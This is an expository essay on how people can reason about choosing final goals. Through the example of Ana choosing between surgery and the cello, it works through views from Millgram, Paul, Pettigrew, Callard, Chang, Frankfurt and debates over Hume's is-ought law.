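People who play games adopt goals far more quickly than Kate did. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes people who play because they want to win from people who try to win because they want the struggle. Players of the second kind adopt the goal of winning so that they can pursue it, which reverses the usual order of choosing means for the sake of an end.

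In Twister, for example, players stretch across a mat of coloured spots until somebody falls over. Falling over is the best part, but it is funny only if the players are trying to stay up. They therefore have to care about staying up, even though the game would be disappointing if everyone succeeded. Afterwards they drop the goal and don't dwell on having failed.

This is good evidence that people can adopt a goal more or less at will, but there are limits. A woman whose mother is seriously ill may play cards all evening without caring who wins, and deciding to care won't make her care. Players also keep their other goals, so they will stop at once if a child gets hurt. And a game has clear rules and ends within hours, while Ana would have to go on caring about surgery for forty years.

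*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) explains why adopting a goal at will shouldn't by itself justify pursuing it. If intending an end gave us a reason to take the means, we could create reasons by an act of will. Ana could resolve on a whim to count every brick in the hospital, and would then have a reason to buy a ladder. The Twister player has a reason to stretch towards the green spot because she and her friends will have fun if they all try, not just because she has resolved to do it. Similarly, if Ana picks surgery because she has to pick something, she has a reason to buy anatomy books only if she had good reason to settle on a career and surgery was one of the good options.

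### Learning what is worth wanting

Millgram argues that we can discover what to want from experience, much as we discover what is true. He describes Michelle, who looked after plants in offices. One tree had almost no leaves left, and she tried to revive it because a replacement would be expensive. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. The tree recovered, and she found this a "big thrill". She came to want to look after trees and then, more generally, to bring living things back to health, and she decided her next job would involve this.

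Millgram thinks Michelle reasoned by something very like induction, which draws a general conclusion from particular observations. In practical reasoning, pleasure takes the place of observation. By pleasure he means the feeling of being engaged in something and wanting to do it. When we open the refrigerator and see milk, we believe there is milk in it without inferring this from anything else. When Michelle enjoyed reviving the tree, she judged just as directly that it was worth doing. Both kinds of judgement can be mistaken. Magicians can deceive our eyes, and a drug addict's pleasure is a poor guide to what is good for him.

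An instrumentalist would say that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and has learned that trees provide it. Millgram answers that this confuses the evidence with what it is evidence for. People who investigate something usually end up more convinced than before, but they were looking for the truth, not conviction. Someone who wanted only conviction could seek out persuasive salesmen, but they would stop convincing her once she realised what she was doing. Similarly, if we decide that our pleasure is not a sign of anything worthwhile, it soon feels hollow. This is plausible for Michelle, who cared about the trees, but less so for simple treats. Millgram has to say that someone who wants chocolate cake wants certain sensations, which they will find desirable, rather than pleasure, and he concedes that his theory is somewhat forced.

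Ana could use the method by experimenting. In an interview, *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram suggests that someone with a large goal can first try the parts most likely to disappoint her. Ana could spend a few night shifts with a surgical team and a fortnight rehearsing with a conductor she dislikes. Bad experiences would be evidence too. Millgram also describes Pat, a dancer who supported herself by waiting on tables. She kept losing jobs and cried all the time. She eventually concluded that she was doing the wrong thing, but it took her a long time to work out what was making her miserable. If Ana dreads going to the hospital, she will have to find out whether she dislikes surgery or just that hospital. A few weeks of watching may also teach her little about what it is like to be a surgeon.

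In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) compares agents that learn their goals in this way with agents that only pursue the goals they already have. A social climber who cares only about his standing among the nobility won't know what to do after a revolution abolishes the aristocracy. An agent that notices what is going well and does more of it can find new goals. But it can also become addicted to a drug that produces the good feeling directly, which couldn't happen to an agent driven only by fixed goals. Millgram says in the interview that instrumentalism would suit a migrating bird, which acquires a desire to fly south when winter approaches. People, however, often have to learn what matters in jobs that didn't exist when their ancestors were evolving.

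The method needs a judgement that an experience was good. A psychologist's record that Ana was absorbed in four rehearsals out of five gives her a reason to play only if being absorbed is a sign that playing is worthwhile. She can ask someone else to look at the milk, but someone else may go to the same rehearsal and be bored. Millgram replies that different things are desirable for different people, which is surely true, but it makes Ana's judgement harder to check. If her brother is bored by a rehearsal she enjoys, he may have missed something in the music, or the music may just not suit him.

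### Are these just more facts about Ana?

Ana's wish for something to live for, her dislike of conflict among her goals, and her delight at a good rehearsal are all psychological facts. A naturalist, who thinks that goals and values are entirely part of the world that the sciences study, can therefore say that none of the three methods needs anything beyond a description of her. Fehige's theory of desire shows how such a description might go. Roughly, something is dear to a person if she would be pleased when she thought about it fully and vividly while calm, sober and awake. In his view, acting rationally is essentially looking after such things as best we can.

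The naturalist is right that these are facts about Ana, and they help a great deal with the causal question because they could explain why she chose surgery, including why she thought her reasons were good. Fehige's theory also suggests a way to answer the attribution question, since an observer could ask what would please Ana if she imagined it properly.

To answer the normative question, we also need to know whether these facts should guide Ana. When she treats her dread of the hospital as a reason against surgery, she does more than notice it. A psychologist could report that she feels this dread and treats it as a reason, and still think she should ignore it.

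In *Oughts and Ends*, Finlay (2021) gives a naturalistic analysis of "ought". He starts with the "ought" we use in predictions, as in "the train ought to be here by six", and interprets it in terms of probability. Advice about means adds the words "in order that". Roughly, if we tell Ana that she ought to study medicine in order that she have a steady income, we are saying something about how likely she is to have that income if she studies medicine. Finlay extends the analysis to oughts that don't seem to depend on any end. But Ana could accept this analysis and still not know which end to put after "in order that".

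### Revising one goal at a time

Since Ana's choice has to start from something she didn't choose, instrumentalists conclude that some of her goals lie beyond the reach of reason. Holists such as Richardson accept that she always has to take something for granted, but deny that it must be the same thing every time. Schmidtz quotes Harry Frankfurt's remark that nobody can ask how he should live unless he already cares about some things. Frankfurt added that these things don't have to stay fixed forever.

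At twenty-two, Ana might give up her wish for fame because it makes her a bad friend. At thirty, she might notice that she keeps some friends only because they flatter her, and use her concern for honesty to decide which friendships to keep. At forty, having learned from her patients how much kindness matters, she might decide that her honesty was often just unkind. By then she would have revised what she wanted from fame, friendship and honesty, but she could not have revised all three at once, because she would have had nothing left to judge them by. Richardson, whom Garver quotes, says that such reasoning doesn't have to stop at any particular place, and that the person deliberating decides when to end it.

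Ana's example answers the claim that we can reason only about means. She wasn't looking for a means to honesty when she decided to be kinder, and any of her goals could eventually be criticized. But as Garver observes, if we accept a goal because of an argument, we may give it up because of a later one, and some people may think it safer to hold their most important goals without reasons.

An instrumentalist can still claim that reasoning shows only how well Ana's goals fit together, and that the whole set is neither rational nor irrational. Someone who preferred the destruction of the world to a scratched finger could have other goals that fit this preference perfectly. Ana could also reach different consistent sets of goals depending on which goal she holds on to first. If she starts with her wish for a steady income, she may gradually give up the idea of a life in music, but if she starts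 with music, she may learn to live with less money.

Beliefs can also be consistent and false, and we rely on observation to correct them. If Millgram is right that pleasure and disappointment are evidence of what is worth wanting, they can correct goals in the same way. A consistent set of goals that made Ana miserable for years would probably contain a mistake, even if she couldn't say where. But if pleasure and disappointment are only further facts about what she likes, the instrumentalist can accept the rest of the holist's account of how she revises her goals and still deny that any of them was ever mistaken.

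## Choices that present values cannot settle

An instrumentalist can advise Ana to find out which career she wants more. This advice doesn't help much if the career she picks will change what she wants, because she may prefer one life at twenty-two and the other at forty. It doesn't help at all if her present values favour neither career.

### Not knowing what it will be like

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), L. A. Paul considers people deciding whether to have a first child. They usually imagine what being a parent would be like for them, compare it with staying childless, and choose whichever seems better. To do this rationally, Paul says, they would have to maximise expected utility at least roughly, which requires estimating how good each life would be for them.

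She argues that they can't make these estimates, and explains why with a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. She couldn't have learned this from her earlier experience, so she also couldn't have known whether the sight would delight or terrify her, or how intensely.

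Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what it is like in a way that nothing else could. It is *personally transformative* if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is epistemically transformative but rarely changes anyone's life. Having a first child, Paul thinks, usually transforms people in both ways. Her argument then runs as follows:

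1. The prospective parents want to choose by what having a child will be like for them.
2. They can't know what it will be like until they have one.
3. They therefore have no rational basis for giving that outcome even an approximate value.
4. Expected utility theory needs a value for every outcome, so they can't use it to choose rationally in this way.

The argument counts equally against deciding to stay childless on this basis. Someone might guess the right value by luck, but that wouldn't make the guess a rational estimate.

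Decision theorists have rules for people who know very little, but Paul argues that these don't help either. Under one rule, *maximin*, you choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. A diner at an unfamiliar restaurant in the American Midwest might use it to order the steak, because bad seafood would be worse than a dull steak. She can do this without knowing how likely the seafood is to be bad, but she has to know how much she would dislike it. She can judge that because she has eaten bad seafood before, but someone deciding whether to have a first child has no experience of being a parent to judge from.

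This seems too pessimistic. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones closely enough to give us partial knowledge of them, and that this is often enough to estimate how likely we are to find a new experience desirable. Pettigrew (2018) defends another response in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which is to describe the outcomes more finely. Instead of putting one value on life as a surgeon, Ana could treat "a surgeon's life that I value at 9" and "a surgeon's life that I value at 3" as separate outcomes. If she thinks the first has a 70 per cent chance and the second a 30 per cent chance, the expected utility of surgery is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2.

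Paul anticipates something like this, saying that we can't tell how good an unknown taste would be from the description "delicious", because we would still need to know how intense it was. She is right about "delicious", but if an outcome is described as "valued at 9", we already know how good it would be. Ana then needs evidence about how likely that outcome is. She can ask surgeons who resemble her how their lives turned out, and spend those few nights with a surgical team.

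Paul's argument also applies only to people who choose largely by what an experience will be like. Ana might choose surgery mainly for what it would do for her patients, which she can learn about from hospital records.

### Which self to consult

Even if Ana could foresee both lives perfectly, she would still face a problem that Bykvist distinguishes from not knowing what the experience would be like. The problem is which self a career-driven woman should consult if she expects that having a child would make her family-oriented.

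Expected utility theory gives no answer, because it works with a single utility function. Ana could use her present one, as a realistic utility maximiser does when it considers changing its goal, but an example from Pettigrew shows a problem with this. Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. The offer looks like a bargain by his present tastes, because he would love the trip today, but he will probably hate it at ninety.

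Relying only on future values can be worse. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will probably come to love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for any other. Her future self would then be glad she hadn't waited, but it still seems clear that she should wait.

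Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as something like a company whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is in charge for now, and has to decide on behalf of them all. She should choose the act with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]

Here a is an act and s is a possible outcome, including how her values would change. P(s | a) is the probability she now gives s if she does a. U₁ to Uₙ are her utilities at different times in her life, and α₁ to αₙ are the weights she gives them, which add up to 1. The formula averages her utilities for each outcome using these weights, then averages the results across outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

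Pettigrew takes the utilities from several of Ana's selves, but the probabilities only from her present beliefs, because beliefs are meant to be true and hers should already reflect whatever her earlier selves learned. He thinks no such argument works for values. If Ana wanted to be a dancer at eight and doesn't now, her present values don't contain that wish the way her present beliefs contain what she learned at school.

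Suppose surgery scores 6 for Ana's present self and 9 for the surgeon she would become. The cello scores 8 for her present self but only 6 for the cellist she would become, because years at a conservatory would raise her standards faster than her playing improved. If we ignore her past selves and assume she is certain of all this, the result depends entirely on the weights:

| Weight on present self | Weight on future self | Surgery | Cello |
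|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.4 | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.4 |

Ana should become a cellist if she gives her present self a weight above 0.6, and a surgeon if she gives it less.

Ana may not be certain that surgery will change her so much. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will never come to like it and will value it at only 5. If that happened, surgery would score 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The expected value of surgery is then 0.7 × 8.4 + 0.3 × 5.2 = 7.44, which is still higher than the cello's 6.4.

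The method has two technical difficulties. The first is that the utilities of different selves need a common scale, as the hedonistic agent's did. Subtracting 5 from every utility that Ana's surgeon self assigns wouldn't change that self's preferences, but surgery would then score 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, and the cello would win even with most of the weight on the future. So Ana needs a way to tell whether a surgeon's 9 is really more than a cellist's 6, and Pettigrew argues that such comparisons are possible.

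The other difficulty is that the answer can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew illustrates this with two friends, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Maura would give a biography of the president a utility of 3 and a political drama −5, and Noni would give them −5 and 3. Each is 75 per cent sure that the film is the kind she likes, so each expects 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 from going. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. If we average their expected utilities, they should go. But their utilities for either kind of film average −1, so they should stay at home if we average those instead.

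The same thing can happen to one person's selves. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of Ana's selves will ever care about. In practice she can only approximate this, because she would have to know in advance what her future selves will care about.

### What should set the weights

Pettigrew finds very few rules that dictate the weights, and thinks those few are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. He denies that a person must weight all her selves equally, since this could alienate her present self from her own decisions. Following Derek Parfit, he suggests that she might reasonably give more weight to the selves she is more closely connected to. Two selves might be connected because they share memories, beliefs or values, or because one made sacrifices that benefit the other.

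Pettigrew thinks we are sometimes obliged to give some weight to values we no longer hold, because of sacrifices our past selves made. Many philosophers think abandoned desires should count for nothing. Richard Brandt, for instance, thought it would be strange to decide what to do partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the example of Roshni, whose grandmother gave up much of her own free time to teach her and hoped she would go to university. After her grandmother dies, Roshni can reasonably let that hope count in favour of going. Pettigrew thinks we can owe something similar to our past selves.

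Ana gave up many afternoons with her friends to practise the cello. Suppose her past self would have scored the cello 10 and surgery 2. If her past self has a weight of 0.2, her present self 0.2 and her future self 0.6, the cello scores 2 + 1.6 + 3.6 = 7.2 and surgery scores 0.4 + 1.2 + 5.4 = 7.0. The past self's scores put the cello ahead. But Ana might reasonably object that she was twelve then, had never been inside a hospital, and was doing what her teachers told her.

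Giving future selves a large weight is also risky because other people may manipulate what those selves value. In a later paper on nudges (ways of steering people's choices without forcing them), Pettigrew discusses a concern that Paul raised with Cass Sunstein. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the person approves of it afterwards. But if the nudge changed her values, she may approve only because of that change. Similarly, a teacher who could make Ana's future self adore the cello would have a powerful way to decide her career for her. Ana could give less weight to a future self whose values someone had manipulated, but the formula doesn't require this.

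Under the formula, Ana therefore has to ask how much each of her selves should count instead of whether to prefer surgery or the cello, and this new question is still normative. The change is progress, because she may find it easier to notice that she is ignoring her future self than to compare two whole careers. A psychologist could also measure how many memories and values two of her selves share, but not whether closer selves should count for more.

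### Choosing an outlook

Economists have used almost the same arithmetic to predict how people's values will change. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues propose that people adopt *worldviews*, which shape how they judge their experiences. In their theory people choose their new values directly, whereas in Pettigrew's examples values often change as a side effect of what someone does.

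In the model, a person takes whichever action her current worldview rates highest, and chooses a worldview for the next period. She can also choose a mixture, such as 70 per cent of one worldview and 30 per cent of another. In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues score each possible next worldview as

(1 − λ) × (how it will rate the action she will then take) + λ × (how her current worldview rates that action)

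and add up these scores over all future periods, counting later ones for less. The number λ lies between 0 and 1. A person with a low λ has what they call high *mindset flexibility*, because she gives most of the weight to her anticipated worldview.

Suppose Ana can now keep her present outlook for good. The cello will then always be worth 8 to her. If she takes on a surgeon's outlook and becomes a surgeon, each future period scores (1 − λ) × 9 + λ × 6 = 9 − 3λ. The two options are equal when λ is one third, so she will change her outlook if λ is 0.2, which gives 8.4, but not if it is 0.5, which gives 7.5.

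The theory makes several predictions about how people change:

- If λ is high enough, someone will keep her worldview for good, provided that it rates the action she takes more highly than any other worldview would.
- Suppose there are two worldviews, and each is the better one to have if you take the action it favours. Someone with a mixture will move straight to one extreme and stay there. Two people who start with nearly the same mixture can therefore end up at opposite extremes, if they start on either side of a threshold.
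- If one worldview would make a person happier whatever she did, she may approach it gradually. She goes on with her old activity while her outlook shifts, and changes what she does only at the last step, even though she can foresee all this from the start.
- Someone who wrongly expects to keep each new worldview forever won't go round in circles. Under the model's assumptions, each change takes her to a worldview that rates its own preferred action more highly than the last one rated its own. She will eventually run out of improvements and stop.

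The prediction of gradual change would fit a musician who spent years thinking more and more like a doctor before she applied to medical school. On this theory, she was choosing a more rewarding way to judge her life, though we often say that such a person discovered a vocation.

Much of the model stays fixed when the person's worldview changes. She doesn't choose which worldviews are available, how highly each one rates each action, or how much she discounts the future. Bernheim and colleagues also consider a version in which she chooses her flexibility for the next period, but she makes that choice with the flexibility she already has.

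In this theory, the weight on the present is a trait that helps explain what someone does, whereas in Pettigrew's she has to set it herself. An economist who knew that Ana's λ was 0.9 could predict that she would stay with music. But if he told her the number, she might conclude that she was being stubborn and ought to give her future self more weight.

### Learning to value something

According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of her 2018 book *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard rejects the assumption that deliberation about such a change ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change takes its own course. She describes *aspiration* as the activity of gradually coming to hold a value that one doesn't yet fully grasp.

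Thomason's review of *Aspiration* applies this to parenthood. People usually move toward becoming parents gradually, rather than by leaping into the unknown. They daydream about it, spend time with other people's children, lose interest and then come back to the idea. At some point they may say "let's go for it", but that moment is only one part of a longer process. Paul would reply that looking after a niece doesn't teach someone what it is like to have a child of her own. Callard can accept this, because her account doesn't require the learning to be complete before the process begins.

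An aspirant's reasons for acting are bound to be incomplete. Suppose Ana starts attending operations because she wants to understand how her uncle died. She also suspects that surgeons see something in the work that she can't see yet, and hopes to learn what it is. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* calls a reason proleptic when the person acting on it recognises it as a poor version of the reason she hopes to have later. Ana can act rationally on her reason because she knows it is incomplete.

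The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* argues that this picture of aspirants is oddly joyless, because Callard's examples, such as a student who wants to learn more about music for its own sake, have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire for it. Many people do seem to start by simply enjoying an activity and learn what is valuable about it by doing more of it, as Michelle did with her trees.

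Ana also needs to know which value to aspire to. She could begin to learn what surgeons value or what professional musicians value, and in either case her partial grasp would give her a reason to continue. Someone may also seem to be learning to see a value when they are only learning to like something. A recruit to a gang, too, starts by vaguely sensing that the older members understand something he doesn't, and later feels that he sees the point. We can call his case a corruption and Ana's an education only if we judge that surgery is worth valuing and the gang isn't.

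### Making a reason by committing

Perhaps Ana has already learned all she can about both careers and neither seems better than the other. A test from the philosopher Ruth Chang suggests that they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But if the hospital offered Ana slightly more money, she would be pleased and still no closer to a decision. The careers do seem comparable, since she can easily see that both are better than a job she would hate. Chang says that such options are *on a par*.

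If Ana neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them, her preferences violate the completeness axiom, so a single utility function can't represent them. Pettigrew suggests using a set of utility functions instead. Suppose every function in Ana's set gives the cello 8, while surgery gets anything from 6 to 9. The extra money raises surgery's range to between 6.1 and 9.1, which still includes 8. Giving weight to her future selves may not settle the choice either. With weights of 0.8 on the present and 0.2 on the future, surgery's original range becomes 6.6 to 9, and the cello scores 7.6, which is still inside it.

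In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) and other work, Chang argues that we can create reasons in this situation by committing ourselves. If Ana commits to surgery, she gives herself a new reason to be a surgeon. That reason may make surgery the better career for her. Tossing a coin, by contrast, would select a career without giving her any further reason to pursue it.

Chang holds that a commitment can create a reason only when an agent's other reasons don't settle what to do. Ana therefore can't give herself a reason to spend a year counting the bricks in the hospital, because her other reasons clearly count against it. When she commits to surgery rather than the cello, she has no decisive reason to commit to one over the other, and Chang can say that this is what makes the choice up to her. It is less clear what stops Ana from withdrawing the commitment after her first terrible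 night shift. If she can cancel the reason whenever she likes, it seems too weak to guide forty years of work, and if she can't, we need to know why an act of will at twenty-two should bind her.

Some philosophers also doubt that two options are ever on a par. Ana may simply not know which career is better, and if so, committing herself to the worse one might not make it the better one.

### What one can't help caring about

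Harry Frankfurt gave the will a smaller role, arguing that what we care about most is often not up to us. Suppose Ana accepts a place at medical school and arranges to sell her cello. When the buyer arrives, she is physically able to hand it over and nobody is stopping her, but she can't bring herself to do it. Frankfurt called this kind of limit *volitional necessity*. It differs from an addict's compulsion because the person doesn't regard it as an alien force. Ana, for example, doesn't wish she were the kind of person who could sell the cello.

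Frankfurt's account seems true to how some people find out what matters to them, and it explains why deciding to care about something often doesn't work. But an inability can come from fear as well as love. A man brought up to think that leaving his village would be a betrayal may be unable to leave, and may be glad that he can't. The account implies that staying is deeply important to him, but he can still wonder whether it should be. Frankfurt thought that people don't have to love something because of its value, since loving it makes it important to them. On that view, asking whether the cello deserves Ana's love is a mistake. If Ana finds that she can't give up surgery either, she will learn that she cares deeply about both, and will still have to choose.

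### Two Anas

We can compare Callard, Chang and Frankfurt by imagining two Anas who are exactly alike until the evening they decide. One becomes a surgeon and the other a cellist, and each is wholehearted about her choice for the rest of her life.

For Callard, each Ana discovers a value that was there before she learned to see it, the first in surgery and the second in music. Both can be right, since more than one thing is valuable, but either might have spent years learning to love something that wasn't worth it. Each also creates something, because by learning to see this value she turns herself into a person who can appreciate it.

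On Chang's view, each Ana's last step creates the reason that makes her career the better one for her, so both can be equally right. They could still have made a mistake earlier, by believing that the careers were on a par when one was better.

If Frankfurt is right, one of them found over that evening that she couldn't give up surgery, and the other that she couldn't give up music. Neither discovered that her career was better or made it so. Each either changed or learned something about herself that she didn't choose. On his view, she could be mistaken about what she cares about, but she couldn't care about the wrong thing.

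## Whether facts can entail what to pursue

If Ana can choose wholeheartedly and still choose wrongly, something has to make her choice wrong. A complete descriptive account of her wouldn't contain the sentence "Ana should be a surgeon", but it might entail it. Many philosophers think that no description could entail a claim about what someone should do. They call this thesis Hume's law. Because it is a claim about entailment, logicians can test it.

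### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume remarked that writers on morality start by proving that God exists or by making observations about human life. At first they connect their terms with "is" and "is not", but suddenly every sentence has an "ought" in it. Hume wanted them to explain how they could deduce this "new relation" from entirely different ones. He said only that such a deduction seemed inconceivable, but philosophers usually attribute to him the view that it is impossible.

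*Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (Pigden, 1989) gives an example from the early work of the logician Arthur Prior. Suppose I argue that I ought to do something because God commands it. The conclusion doesn't follow unless I add that I ought to do whatever God commands, which is itself a moral principle. A premise like this, which links a descriptive claim to a claim about what someone should do, is a *bridge principle*. To get from "surgery would help more people than music would" to "I should be a surgeon", Ana would need a bridge principle such as "I should choose the career that helps the most people".

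Hume's law is that purely descriptive premises cannot entail a claim about what anyone should do without a bridge principle or some other normative premise. Premises entail a conclusion if logic alone guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are. The philosopher John Searle attacked the law in nearly this form. Flew, who defended it, remarked that Searle gave no precise references to anyone who held it.

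According to Pigden, Hume was probably thinking of syllogisms. In a valid syllogism, such as "all surgeons are tired, Ana is a surgeon, so Ana is tired", the conclusion never contains a term that the premises lack, so it can't contain an "ought" unless a premise does. But many other kinds of argument are valid in modern logic, and some of them have conclusions with new terms.

### Prior's dilemma

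Prior had defended Hume's law, but he changed his mind in 1960 because of arguments like this one:

- Tea is a common drink in England.
- Therefore, either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The argument is valid, because any statement entails "either that statement or another one". Its premise is descriptive. If its conclusion is normative, Hume's law is false. If its conclusion is descriptive, we can use it as a premise in another argument:

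- Tea is not a common drink in England.
- Either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, and its conclusion is certainly normative. So if the "either … or" sentence is descriptive, two descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion, and Hume's law is again false.

Prior's arguments seem like a trick. Pigden points out that we could use the same arguments to show that all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, though nobody thinks we can learn about hedgehogs from facts about tea. The first argument stays valid whatever words we put after "or", so the "ought" in its conclusion contributes nothing to its validity.

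Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, shows that we can't save Hume's law by applying it only to simple conclusions, with no "either … or" in them. "Either Jane ought to eat tomato soup or Ange ought to buy garlic bread" is a substantive claim about what people ought to do, so the law should cover it. Facts also entail some simple conclusions. Suppose "to flurg" means to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. If Lauren is in front of children, it follows that she ought not to flurg. But anyone who wants to know what Lauren ought not to do still has to find out which acts count as flurging.

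### Changing only the norms

Gillian Russell offers a better repair in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. She counts a sentence as normative if changing only the norms could turn it from true to false, or the reverse, whether or not it contains the word "ought". She makes this precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Some of these worlds are ideal according to the norms, and a person ought to do something if they do it in every ideal world.

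Suppose there are just three possible worlds. Ana becomes a surgeon in one, a cellist in another and a gardener in the third, and she never combines two of these careers. Suppose also that she will in fact become a cellist. We can now change which worlds are ideal and see what happens to four sentences:

| Which worlds are ideal | Ana will be a cellist | Ana can't be both a surgeon and a cellist | Ana ought to be a surgeon | It is not the case that Ana ought to be both |
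|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon only | True | True | True | True |
| Cellist only | True | True | False | True |
| Surgeon and cellist | True | True | False | True |

The sentences about what Ana will and can do are true in every row, so they are descriptive. "Ana ought to be a surgeon" is true in only one row. Neither descriptive sentence entails it, since both are true in rows where it is false.

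Russell proves a general theorem by the same reasoning. Suppose that changing the norms can't make a set of premises false. Suppose also that in some situation where the premises are true, changing the norms would make the conclusion false. After that change, the premises are still true but the conclusion is false, so the premises don't entail the conclusion.

The theorem allows exceptions. Because Ana can't be both a surgeon and a cellist, it is not the case that she ought to be both. George Mavrodes used arguments of this kind against Hume's law in 1964, relying on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Russell accepts that these arguments are valid. If Ana is both in no possible world, then she is both in no ideal world, whichever worlds are ideal. A description can therefore rule out an impossible goal, but Ana already knew that she would have to choose between the two.

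Russell treats Prior's arguments similarly. If tea is a common drink in England, then "either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot" is true whatever the norms are. Prior's other argument uses that sentence as a premise and adds that tea is not a common drink in England. If it isn't, the truth of the "either … or" sentence depends on the norms, so the premises together are normative.

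These exceptions include every valid argument from descriptive premises, because if the premises entail a conclusion, changing the norms can never make it false while the premises are true. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude such arguments, but it shows that their conclusions must be true under any norms, given the premises. In Russell's model, any possible world could be the only ideal one. So a description could entail that Ana ought to be a surgeon only if it also entailed that she becomes one in every possible world, which would mean that she had no alternative.

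In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, a response to an earlier version of the theorem, Vranas (2010) counts this as a failure of Hume's law, because "this is necessary" entails "this is obligatory". It seems odd that we should be obliged to do whatever we can't avoid. But Ana can't use this entailment to choose a career, because more than one is open to her.

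Singer explains why valid arguments from descriptive premises leave an undecided person undecided. Suppose Ana is sure of all the relevant facts but can't choose between the standard of helping as many people as possible, which favours surgery, and the standard of doing what she loves most, which favours the cello. Every descriptive premise she accepts is compatible with both standards, and so is everything that follows from those premises, so no number of such arguments will rule out either standard for her. New information could settle her choice if she already accepted a bridge principle such as "if the country is short of surgeons, I should be one".

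Russell's theorem doesn't show that claims about what we ought to do are mere expressions of feeling. In a review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, Pigden (2025) notes that she proves in much the same way that statements about the past don't entail substantive statements about the future, and nobody concludes from that proof that there are no truths about the future.

### What a promise entails

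Searle, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to refute Hume's law with an ordinary example:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones promised to pay Smith the money.
3. So he took on an obligation to pay it.
4. So he has an obligation to pay it.
5. So he ought to pay it.

Searle adds premises to connect the steps, for example that Jones spoke in normal circumstances, that making a promise is taking on an obligation, and that other things are equal. He thinks none of these is a moral principle.

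The usual reply is that the argument relies on two senses of "promised". In the first sense, Jones promised if he did what the people around him call promising. An anthropologist could observe that he did, and that according to them he ought to pay, but it wouldn't follow from these purely descriptive observations that he really ought to pay. In the second sense, "promised" means that Jones is really bound by his words. The conclusion then follows, but we need more than the observed facts to establish that he promised. Sikora (1975) agrees that a promise entails at least a prima facie obligation, meaning one that other considerations might outweigh, but denies that we can tell on purely factual grounds that someone has promised. Searle discusses the anthropologist example and rejects the objection. He is right that people normally use "promised" in the second sense, but this seems to support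 Sikora.

The problem is clearer with duelling, a custom we no longer follow. Under the old codes, a gentleman who received a proper challenge was obliged to fight. A historian can establish that a man was so challenged and conclude that, by the code, he ought to have fought. Hardly anyone now would conclude without that qualification that he ought to have fought, because we reject the rules of duelling. We do think that Jones ought to pay, because we accept the rules of promising.

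Even if Searle's derivation works, it would settle few choices of goals. Suppose Ana promised her uncle that she would become a surgeon. It would follow that she ought to become one, other things being equal. But her love of the cello might mean that other things aren't equal, and she would have to judge that for herself.

### What follows from wanting something

Suppose Ana does want to be a surgeon, and medical training is necessary for becoming one. It seems to follow that she ought to train. But this argument also needs a bridge principle, presumably that people ought to take the necessary means to their ends. We can understand that principle in two ways:

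- If you have an end, then you ought to take the necessary means to it.
- You ought to make sure that, if you have an end, you take the necessary means to it.

The difference matters when the end is bad. If a man wants to murder his rival and needs more poison to do it, the first version implies that he ought to get more poison. On the second, he can do as he ought by giving up his plan.

Russell's model shows why the second version doesn't imply that Ana ought to train. Suppose there are two ideal worlds. In one, Ana wants to be a surgeon and trains. In the other, she has given up that goal and doesn't train. She meets the requirement in both worlds, because in each she trains if she wants to be a surgeon. But she trains in only one of them, so it isn't true that she ought to train, even if she now wants to be a surgeon more than anything. It follows at most that she ought to train or give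 up the goal.

Instrumentalists think that reason governs only our choice of means, but even they need the principle that we should either take the necessary means to our goals or give up those goals. This principle is a norm, and we can't derive it from the fact that someone wants something. It also doesn't favour one final goal over another. If Ana wanted to be a cellist, it would require her either to practise or to give up that goal.

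In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes our practice of evaluating choices as having a slot for norms or goals. We can ask, for example, what someone ought to do by the standards of Kant's ethics, or in order to become rich. Once we fill the slot, the facts alone may settle what the person ought to do, which is probably why many practical arguments appear to contain only facts. When a doctor tells a patient to stop smoking because it causes cancer, she doesn't need to add that he should try to stay healthy.

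### The open question

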